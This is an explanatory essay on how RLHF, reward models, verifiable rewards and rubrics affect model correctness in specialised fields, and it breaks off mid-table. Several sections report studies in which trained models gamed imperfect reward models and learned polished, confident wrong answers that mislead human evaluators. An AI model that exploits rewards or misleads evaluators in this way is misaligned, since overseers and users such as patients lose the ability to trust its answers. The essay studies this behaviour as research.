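# Whether preference-based fine-tuning hides persistent capability gaps in specialised domains

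## How preference-based fine-tuning works, and what hiding a gap would mean

Preference-based fine-tuning further trains a language model on judgements of which of two or more answers is better. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant around the time ChatGPT appeared. The judgements come from people called labellers. For mathematics, science and medicine, AI companies often buy them from people trained in the field, and Fast Company Middle East describes a marked shift towards labellers with master's degrees and doctorates. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), the start-up Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day.

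People disagree about whether this spending makes models more competent. A judgement records what a person thought of an answer, and people sometimes like wrong answers. Tuning on chemists' preferences could therefore make a model better at chemistry, but where the chemists miss errors, it could instead make the model better only at writing answers they approve of.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and gives the model most of its knowledge. The developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's attempt to make GPT-3 follow instructions. The resulting InstructGPT models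 are long obsolete, but the paper documents each stage of training in unusual detail.

In the next stage, labellers write the answers they would like to see, called demonstrations, and the developer trains the base model to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors for their labelling, and used roughly 13,000 prompts at this stage.

Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt and a labeller ranks them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says the main reason for using comparisons is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Two labellers agreed on about 73% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Labellers often record how strongly they prefer an answer,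 on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly discard the strength and keep only the winner. Lambert notes that the winner may still be wrong, because it only has to be better than the other answers shown.

People cannot score every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the reward r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to choices:

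P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two.

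Only the difference between rewards enters the formula. Lambert points out that adding ten to every reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero that separates right answers from wrong ones, and a pair of wrong answers trains the reward model in the same way as a pair with one right answer. The resulting model can imitate the labellers quite well. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four groups of labellers and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted about 70% of the fifth group's choices, not far below the rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

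In the last stage the language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of it from the start of this stage. The first term is the average reward. The second penalises drift from π_ref. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the two models' answer probabilities have moved apart, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, training tends to produce odd text that scores well with the reward model but has little other merit. However, the penalty also makes it harder to move probability onto answers that the starting model almost never gave.

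Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model is unlikely to have known more, so this was an early sign that people's preferences can diverge from how much a model knows. The tuning still brought real gains. The small model followed instructions better, and when answers had to keep to a supplied text, the tuned models invented material about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%).

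*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a common alternative, direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward score and trains the language model directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

Current recipes have many more stages. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples to imitate, then about a million preference pairs, then a short run of reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with automatically checkable answers. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models for different fields, then merging them into one. According to Lambert, no open model has yet come with its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. So an outsider who finds a weakness in a finished model can rarely tell which stage is responsible for it.

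### What experts supply

Experts contribute to these stages in several ways, and some of their contributions say much more about correctness than others.

Demonstrations take the most work to produce. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* gives the example of biology PhDs asked to summarise the laboratory methods for testing many variants of regulatory DNA at once, compare them, and recommend one that fits a budget of $50,000. One company paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer such questions, which took about two hours each. A model trained on the answers learns from each expert's full reply, including any mistakes.

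A comparison takes less work and yields much less information. It also combines several qualities in one verdict. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* found that many job descriptions for this work include ensuring the "accuracy, clarity, and natural flow" of chatbot answers. Accuracy concerns correctness, while flow is a matter of polish, meaning features such as fluency, length, layout and an assured tone that please readers whether or not the answer is right. When only the preferred answer is recorded, nobody can tell from that record which quality decided the choice.

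Step-by-step marks are more informative. An expert marks each step of a derivation as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the developer trains a reward model to predict the marks. The alternative, an outcome label, is a single mark for the final answer, so it gives full credit to a correct number reached by an invalid argument.

Rubrics are checklists for a particular question. In Shan and Shao's formulation, a judge scores the answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. Rubrics suit medicine because, as *ConRub-Med* (2026) observes, a medical answer can be partly correct but incomplete, or can contain one unsafe claim among useful material. Physicians write well-grounded rubrics, but having them write one for every question is too expensive, so models often write them instead. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI models used a reference answer to write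 7 to 20 items for each medical or scientific question, and classed each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

A person or, more often, a model must still decide whether an answer meets each item. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that model judges give high scores on a criterion even when the answer lacks the required information, and that answers can keep their credit after that information is deleted. A rubric score is thus still a judgement, though a more specific one than "A is better than B".

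A verifiable reward, by contrast, comes from a program that checks the answer. The program might run tests on code, compare a number with a known result, or run a formal proof through a proof checker. Nobody's impression of the answer affects the reward, so polished presentation doesn't raise it. The method has helped most in mathematics and software, where such checks are plentiful. It rewards only what the check covers, so a bad program can pass if the tests aren't thorough. Much of medicine and a good deal of science have no automatic check, so those fields rely heavily on expert judgement.

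### Three scores

Correctness, human approval and the reward model's imitation of approval are separate quantities. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how they change when a model goes through RLHF.

An answer is correct if it is right by the best available standard, regardless of what labellers think of it. That standard may be a set of tests or the judgement of several experts working without a time limit, though expert judgement is too expensive to apply to every answer in training. Approval is how often people judge an answer to be correct or good. These people usually work alone and have a few minutes for each answer. The reward model's score is an automatic substitute for approval that costs less than paying people to judge each answer.

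RLHF directly optimises the reward model's score, not correctness or human approval. If the score rises while correctness stays the same, the model has exploited a flaw in the reward model. People often don't share that flaw. Wen and colleagues cite a summarising system that scored well on an automatic measure but produced barely readable summaries, which anyone could recognise as bad and reject. The exploitation is harmful when the reward model has learned a human weakness, such as trust in a confident argument, from the judgements it imitates. An answer that exploits the reward model will then work on people too, and approval will rise along with the score.

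A measure can improve while the thing it stands for remains uncertain, and this problem extends beyond RLHF. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, finds it in benchmark scores and safety metrics as well as in reward signals.

### What it means to hide a gap

A capability gap is a class of tasks in a field on which a model consistently fails, even with good prompting and ample resources. A gap is persistent if it remains after the fine-tuning that was meant to close it. Fine-tuning hides a gap if it raises approval of the model's answers on those tasks by clearly more than it raises their correctness, so that the failures become harder to notice. Neither the developer nor the model has to intend this.

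In an invented example, a model answers 100 science questions, and raters approve or reject each answer. Before tuning, the model gets 50 right, and the raters approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. After tuning, it gets 52 right, and the raters approve 85% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones.

| Out of 100 answers (invented figures) | Before tuning | After tuning |
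|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 52 |
| Right and approved | 40 | 44.2 |
| Wrong | 50 | 48 |
| Wrong but approved | 20 | 31.2 |
| Approved in all | 60 | 75.4 |
| Wrong and rejected | 30 | 16.8 |

Correctness has risen by 2 points and approval by about 15. A developer who looks only at approval would conclude that the model is much better. A developer who looks for weaknesses by reading the rejected answers used to find 30 real failures and now finds about 17, although the model fails almost as often as before.

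A rise in approval alone would not show that tuning had hidden a gap. Suppose the tuning had left the wrong answers unchanged and made the right ones clearer, so that raters approved all 50 right answers instead of 40. Approval would have risen by 10 points with no gain in correctness, and the failures would be no harder to see. In the invented model, the sign of hiding is the rise in the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people judge to be correct, from 40% to 65%. Of the 15.4 points of extra approval, 11.2 come from wrong answers.

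Even the false positive rate can mislead, because it will rise if tuning fixes the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones, although no single answer has become more persuasive. Wen and colleagues guard against this by counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning. In the invented example, the effect would be small. If tuning corrected two wrong answers that the raters had already rejected, and made no right answers wrong, this alone would raise the rate from 40% to about 42%. The rest of the rise has to come from wrong answers that look better than they used to.

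It also matters who the gap is hidden from. When labellers miss an error, they reward it, and further training on the same kind of judgement will tend to entrench it. Developers usually catch a bad model by reading a few of its answers, but Wen and colleagues point out that developers are human and may also be taken in by a convincing wrong answer. Even when a developer knows from tests with an answer key that a model is weak at, say, drug interactions, a patient who reads one fluent answer about two drugs cannot tell whether it is right. Users also sometimes discover errors that labellers missed, as when a program that every labeller approved crashes on the user's machine.

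A model that answers wrongly may lack an ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. For instance, tuning may have made it agree with a mistaken premise in the question, when a neutral wording would have drawn the right answer. Getting a model to use an ability it already has is called elicitation. If better prompting reliably brings out right answers, there was no capability gap in the sense above, however bad the ordinary answers looked, and a modest amount of further training may be enough to change them. A missing ability has to be added, for example through new data, long training against a reliable check, or a larger model.

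People who agree on all these terms may still disagree about what the tuning does. Some think it hides weaknesses, because it rewards whatever labellers approve and labellers overlook errors. Others think it repairs them, because experts notice the errors and their feedback trains the model to stop making them. Still others think comparisons carry too little information to repair a weakness in a specialised field, so the gap remains after tuning, whether or not it is hidden.

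## The case that preference training hides weaknesses

People who think that preference-based fine-tuning hides weaknesses don't have to assume that labellers are careless. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Labellers judge answers partly by polish, and polish makes them less likely to notice an error.
2. A reward model trained on their choices therefore learns to reward polish as well as correctness.
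3. Reinforcement learning moves the language model towards whatever the reward model overvalues.
4. On tasks that the model cannot do, it can make its answers more polished much more easily than it can make them correct.
5. So approval rises faster than correctness, and the difference is largest on the tasks where the model is weakest.

Researchers have tested each of the claims about labellers, reward models and reinforcement learning. The claim that polish is easier to achieve than correctness rests partly on arithmetic. The conclusion also depends on whether the people who approve the answers overrate polish, as the reward model does.

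### How polish affects labellers

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, looked for the reasons behind 18,319 choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They showed GPT-4o each pair of answers and the person's choice, and asked what could explain it. GPT-4o cited clarity in 48% of cases, thoroughness in 39% and accuracy in 29%. These are a model's guesses about people's motives, and accuracy can't decide a choice between two equally accurate answers. Even so, people often seem to choose on grounds other than accuracy.

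That would do little harm if labellers still noticed the errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects the errors they notice. The models it used are now obsolete, but the experiment is still relevant because it studied human judgement. The researchers gave several models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers then marked the errors in the answers, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

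| Hidden instruction | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, yet the crowd workers found errors in them less than a third as often. Part of the difference in true error rates probably comes from length, since the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers also knew what they were testing when they checked the answers themselves. The tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a chemist would judge chemistry.

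Hosking and colleagues asked one group of workers to mark errors and another to score overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a developer who collects only an overall score will see little sign of them.

### How reward models score polish

Researchers can test whether a reward model overvalues polish by comparing its scores for a plain right answer and a polished wrong one. In the best-known test of this kind, *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to produce a right and a wrong answer to each question, each in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. They then counted how often each of nearly 40 reward models scored the right answer higher.

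The reward model with the best overall result chose the right answer 89.0% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style. When the wrong answer was more elaborate, the model's accuracy fell to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. Its accuracy in those cases was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so in those fields an elaborate wrong answer usually scored higher than a plain right one. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. The false sentence scored 4.66 with an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

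Developers have since made a lot of progress on this test. An 8-billion-parameter model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) scored 70.1% on the pairs where style favours the wrong answer. It still did much better on the pairs where style favours the right one, scoring 91.9%.

The newest test, from September 2026, covers five smaller reward models, several of them a few years old. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) found in *BiasReducer* that these models averaged 52.5% on the hard pairs from *RM-Bench*. On a new set of Arena pairs, in which style conflicts with the choice a person made, the models agreed with the person only 20% to 51% of the time. This second result complicates the argument, because people chose the less polished answers while the reward models often scored the polished ones higher. Training against these models would therefore tend to produce answers that people reject.

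Tone is a more promising candidate, because people and reward models seem to err in the same direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model in a prominent ranking. They added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they were hedged, and the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the right answer was hedged. Training on such scores rewards a language model for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

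Fein and colleagues also found that several newer reward models penalise long answers, apparently because their developers had worked to remove earlier models' preference for length. A short wrong answer can then score higher than a longer right one. So the feature that reward models overvalue can change from one generation to the next.

### What happens when training pushes harder

A small bias in a reward model does little damage on ordinary answers. Training makes the bias matter more because it favours high-scoring answers, including some that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long mathematical answer, full of reasoning steps, that scored in the 99.8th percentile but was incorrect.

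The name for this is overoptimisation: the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how it develops, using GPT-3 models that are now history. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of the labellers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices and then trained a language model against the smaller ones. They treated the gold model's score as the true reward. Under reinforcement learning it followed this law:

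R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so it measures how far training has moved the language model. The constant α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. The curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the true reward there is β times d. The true reward returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

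The table shows one curve, calculated with α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, and on the assumption that the reward model's score rises by one point for each unit of d. Gao and colleagues found that this score does eventually grow roughly in proportion to d.

| d | KL divergence (d²) | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
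| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1.78 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 144 | 12 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 256 | 16 | −1.74 |

The true reward peaks at 1.79 when d is about 4.5. Between d = 4 and d = 8, the reward model's score doubles while the true reward falls by a quarter. By d = 16, the answers are worse than they were before training. A better reward model delays this decline. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and lowering β to 0.3 in this example would move the peak to about d = 10.3 and raise it to 3.1.

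The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation and two similar methods to tune small models to summarise Reddit posts. The law fitted these results too, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. When the researchers let the models move far from their starting point, quality peaked after about a quarter of the training data and then declined.

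Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also accounted for the amount of preference data, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the limit set by the data by only about 41%. Their theory also discounts M according to how many of the comparisons are relevant to the question. So further tuning on all subjects at once could still be improving a model's everyday conversation when it is already making the model worse at toxicology, where it has few relevant comparisons.

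A developer can avoid the decline by stopping near the peak, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty works much like stopping early. But finding the peak requires measuring the true reward, which is easy when a program can check the answers and expensive when only a specialist can.

However, this law supports only part of the argument. Because the gold model replaces the labellers, the curve shows how the reward model's score diverges from approval. It leaves out the labellers' own mistakes, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Tuning can hide a gap only if approval also diverges from correctness, and Wen and colleagues measured that divergence with human evaluators.

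Training against an imperfect reward model does not always do visible harm. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a strong recent reward model for 600 steps, and its accuracy and stated confidence stayed about the same. When they added a penalty for long answers, the answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its score on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the damage. The experiment counts against the idea that ordinary RLHF inevitably makes a model overconfident. It also shows that correcting a reward's bias towards one superficial quality, such as length, can push a model towards another, such as confidence.

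### Why weak fields are most exposed

Reinforcement learning mostly works by making a model more likely to give some of the answers it already produces. Suppose a model produces 16 answers to a question and a flawless judge picks the best. If each answer has a 50% chance of being right, at least one is almost certainly right. If each has a 1% chance, all 16 will be wrong about 85% of the time, and the judge can then only pick the wrong answer that looks best.

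A formula from Gao and colleagues makes the same point for less extreme cases. Treat the reward as correctness plus an unrelated bonus for polish, both normally distributed. When training selects answers with a higher reward, the share of the gain that goes to correctness is

Var(correctness) / (Var(correctness) + Var(polish))

where Var is the variance among the model's answers. If the two vary equally, half of the gain is real. If nearly all the answers are equally wrong, correctness hardly varies, and almost the whole gain is polish.

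*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) is the clearest demonstration that a model can learn to give polished answers without becoming more competent. The researchers trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters to imitate a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged about 70% of the best imitation's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic knowledge, the imitations did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes did worse.

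One test question was how "actor-critic" learning algorithms improve on an older method. ChatGPT's answer had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, and was mostly correct. The imitation model's answer had the same structure and authoritative tone, but its account of the differences was wrong throughout. This shows that tens of thousands of examples can teach a model to sound like an expert without making it one, and that crowd workers may not notice. The model was trained by imitation rather than preference tuning, so the result doesn't show that RLHF has the same effect.

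Rafailov and colleagues found a related pattern in preference tuning itself. Answer length explained much more of what the smallest model learned from the preferences than of what the larger ones learned. They suggest that a model with limited capacity falls back on simple features.

Specialised fields combine these conditions. Models have seen less text about them, so there are more questions to which nearly all of a model's answers are wrong. Finding a mistake in a dosage calculation or a proof takes time and training, while clear layout and a confident tone are obvious at a glance. Gudibande and colleagues left coding questions out of their human comparison because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably. The argument is much weaker if expert labellers catch the errors. It also implies little harm in any field where a model is already strong, even a specialised one.

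### Demonstrations beyond the model's knowledge

Training on expert-written answers could cause a similar problem, even without comparisons or a reward model. Suppose a pharmacologist writes that one drug raises the level of another because both depend on the same liver enzyme, and the developer trains a model to imitate the answer. The example teaches the model how to present this fact if it learned the fact in pretraining, but otherwise trains it to state something it has no basis for. After enough such examples, the model may learn to answer any pharmacology question specifically and confidently.

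Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions and a version of Google's PaLM 2, now obsolete. They sorted the training questions by whether the model could already answer them, then varied the share of questions it couldn't answer. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly. As it learned them, it made more mistakes about things it had previously known, and these mistakes increased in proportion to the number of unfamiliar facts it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of these mistakes, because the model had learned few of the unfamiliar facts by then.

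The experiment measured wrong answers but not whether anyone believed them, so it establishes only part of the argument. Training on new facts doesn't always do harm. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 of ChatGPT's answers to one narrow type of factual question, its accuracy on that type rose sharply and approached ChatGPT's. The risk is probably greatest when demonstrations are spread thinly across a large field, because the training data then repeats the style of an expert answer many times but includes each fact only once.

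### When polish and correctness go together

An objection is that polished answers are often better. People who understand a subject tend to explain it clearly, and a derivation that shows its steps is easier to check than a bare result. If clear and thorough answers are also more likely to be right, rewarding clarity and thoroughness could raise correctness. Some evidence fits this. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in 18.6% of answers written in complex, technical language, compared with 25.0% of those in simple language. In the overoptimisation law, too, the true reward rises before it falls.

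Whether the objection succeeds depends on why the two go together. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. Assertiveness is a worse case, because it correlated strongly with the quality scores that Hosking and colleagues collected (0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), even though the answers written to be assertive contained factual errors more often than the cautious ones did. Rewarding visible reasoning may well help a model that can do the reasoning, since writing out the steps gives it a chance to get them right, but a model that can't will learn to write steps that look right.

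It also seems possible to remove some of the polish without losing quality. In the *BiasReducer* experiments, Liu and colleagues made a reward model depend less on features such as length and confidence, then trained language models against the edited version. Those models padded their answers less and flattered the user less, while Claude Sonnet 5, the judge, rated their quality about the same. Much of the extra polish had apparently not made the answers better, although a model judge may miss some of the same errors that people miss.

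## The case that expert feedback repairs weaknesses

The argument that tuning hides weaknesses depends on labellers missing errors, and developers hire experts to catch more of them. A pharmacist who notices a wrong dose will reject the answer even if it is well written, and training on many such rejections should make wrong doses rarer.

Expert feedback can work even if the experts sometimes err. Suppose they choose the right answer over a wrong one 70% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that fits those choices scores right answers about 0.85 points higher than wrong ones, because σ(0.85) is about 0.70. Training then favours right answers. If five such experts judge the same pair independently, their majority is right about 84% of the time. But adding experts doesn't correct a mistake they all share, such as trusting an assured tone, so the argument depends on labellers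 being able to see the errors.

Because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, experts could also train a model to do things they would struggle to demonstrate. A chemist might need a day to devise a synthesis but only a minute to see that a proposed reagent would destroy part of the molecule. But a subtle mistake in a long proof can take days to find.

A failed attempt to replicate the experiment by Wen and colleagues also gives this view some support, but the best evidence for it comes from feedback that is more precise than a comparison of responses.

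### Marking the step that went wrong

If a ten-step derivation fails at step seven, marking each step locates the error, while marking only the final answer leaves open which of the ten steps is wrong.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which OpenAI first released in 2023, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) tested how much feedback on individual steps helps. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition maths problems from the MATH dataset, one step per line. Labellers marked the steps, and training used only the marks up to the first incorrect step. The labellers produced about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

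The researchers deliberately looked for solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They then retrained it on the new marks and repeated the search. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions in a similar way made the marks about 2.6 times as efficient. This procedure targets the convincing wrong answers that worry people who think tuning hides weaknesses.

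The trained reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these estimates to score the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one step drops to 0.30, the score falls to 0.25, even with the other nine still at 0.98.

In the main test, the GPT-4 model generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 unseen problems, and the reward model picked one solution per problem. Lightman and colleagues compared these choices with those of a second reward model, trained only on whether final answers were right, and with a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer. They repeated the test on recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions per question.

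| Percentage of problems solved | Step-level reward model | Outcome-only reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 78.2 | 72.4 | 69.6 |
| AP Calculus (45) | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics (45) | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 (84) | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |

On MATH, the step-level model's lead grew as the number of solutions to choose from increased. If it had scored polish far too highly, the extra solutions would have given it more chances to pick a polished wrong answer.

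The two reward models had different training data, so the main comparison isn't quite fair. The outcome-only model had about ten times as many solutions to learn from, but those solutions hadn't been selected for being deceptive. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment that used the large step-level model instead of human labellers to mark the same solutions in different ways. Training on step marks still worked better, whatever the amount of data, partly because checking only the final answer counts some invalid reasoning as correct.

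This is strong evidence that step marks carry usable information about correctness, but it doesn't show that training on them closes a gap. The researchers used the reward model only to choose among the solution-writing model's answers, not to train that model, and if all 1,860 answers had been wrong, no choice could have helped. They also used an answer key to identify the wrong solutions before any labeller saw them. Much of medicine has no such key, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) treats it as an open question whether step-level training on mathematics carries over to fields such as medicine, law and biology, where errors are less clear-cut.

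Developers have since found cheaper sources of step marks. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reports that hiring experts to mark steps by hand is difficult to scale. One alternative is to have the model continue many times from each step and count how often it reaches the known answer. If six of eight continuations from step six succeed but none of eight from step seven do, step seven is probably wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead gets its marks from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

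However, a step-level reward model is still a trained model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is opaque and open to gaming, problems that automatic checks had removed for final answers. So where a program can check the answer, many developers now use the result of that check as the reward.

### Rewards from checks and rubrics

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, usually works on groups of answers. The model answers the same problem several times, and a program gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A widely used algorithm called GRPO then computes an advantage for each answer:

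A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang et al., 2026) reports results for five small models on 500 MATH problems. Ordinary RLVR raised the share that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved at the first attempt from 49.8% to 66.4%. The grading was automatic, so more persuasive writing can't explain the gain. The benefit varied a lot between models, and one model's score fell from 15.2% to 13.4%.

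Rubrics extend this approach to questions that a program cannot mark. When an expert writes "warns that this drug raises the risk of bleeding" as a criterion, part of the reward depends on that fact, and a fluent answer that omits it loses that part. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes several encouraging results. In mathematics, researchers have used rubrics to penalise spurious steps that a simple right-or-wrong reward would accept. Others combined verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubric rewards for open ones, and the combination performed better than either alone.

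The survey's clearest example of using expert-written rubrics as rewards involves complex instructions, not medicine or science. Training on these rubrics improved models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, including on unfamiliar tests of AI agents. *Rubrics as Rewards* covers medicine and science, but models wrote its rubrics. The case for expert-written rubrics in these fields therefore rests partly on extrapolation.

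### Whether training adds ability or only elicits it

Even a flawless reward may not repair a gap. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, every reward is 0, so the mean and every advantage are also 0. As Cai and colleagues point out, the model then learns nothing from the problem. Such problems most need repair, but training gets the most signal from problems the model sometimes solves.

Researchers therefore disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or only elicits the ones it has. They usually test this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

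1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in one of every hundred attempts on average will almost always fail at k = 1, but at k = 256 it has a 92% chance of at least one success.

In a hypothetical example, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance on seven of them and no chance on the other three. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 63% because it is far more reliable on the seven, but its pass@64 falls from nearly 100% to 70% because it can no longer solve the other three.

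In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily.

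Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a school mathematics test. The base model had solved 25 of these problems and had given at least one valid argument for 24 of them. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could already produce them. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning raised pass@k throughout.

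Later studies report gains beyond the starting model. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained agent's best result in two attempts at knowledge tasks beat the base model's best in sixteen. However, the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed many more than sixteen attempts to catch up with the trained models.

Cai and colleagues measured pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Ordinary RLVR lowered the average across their five models by 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. The researchers then added a step before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, training the model on a stronger model's worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability. This raised average pass@256 to 9.8 points above that of the base models. The new models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed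 to solve in 256 attempts, but they failed to solve 38 that the base models had solved.

The new ability probably came from the worked solutions at least as much as from the reward. This still supports the view that expert feedback repairs weaknesses, because experts can write worked solutions too, and a model may need surprisingly few of them.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer depends on what the model can do beforehand, and tested this on artificial tasks. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds three to the first digit. Each test problem chains two to four operations and requires both kinds. Qu gave small models different amounts of practice, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

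| Practice before reinforcement learning | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, never mixed in a chain | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
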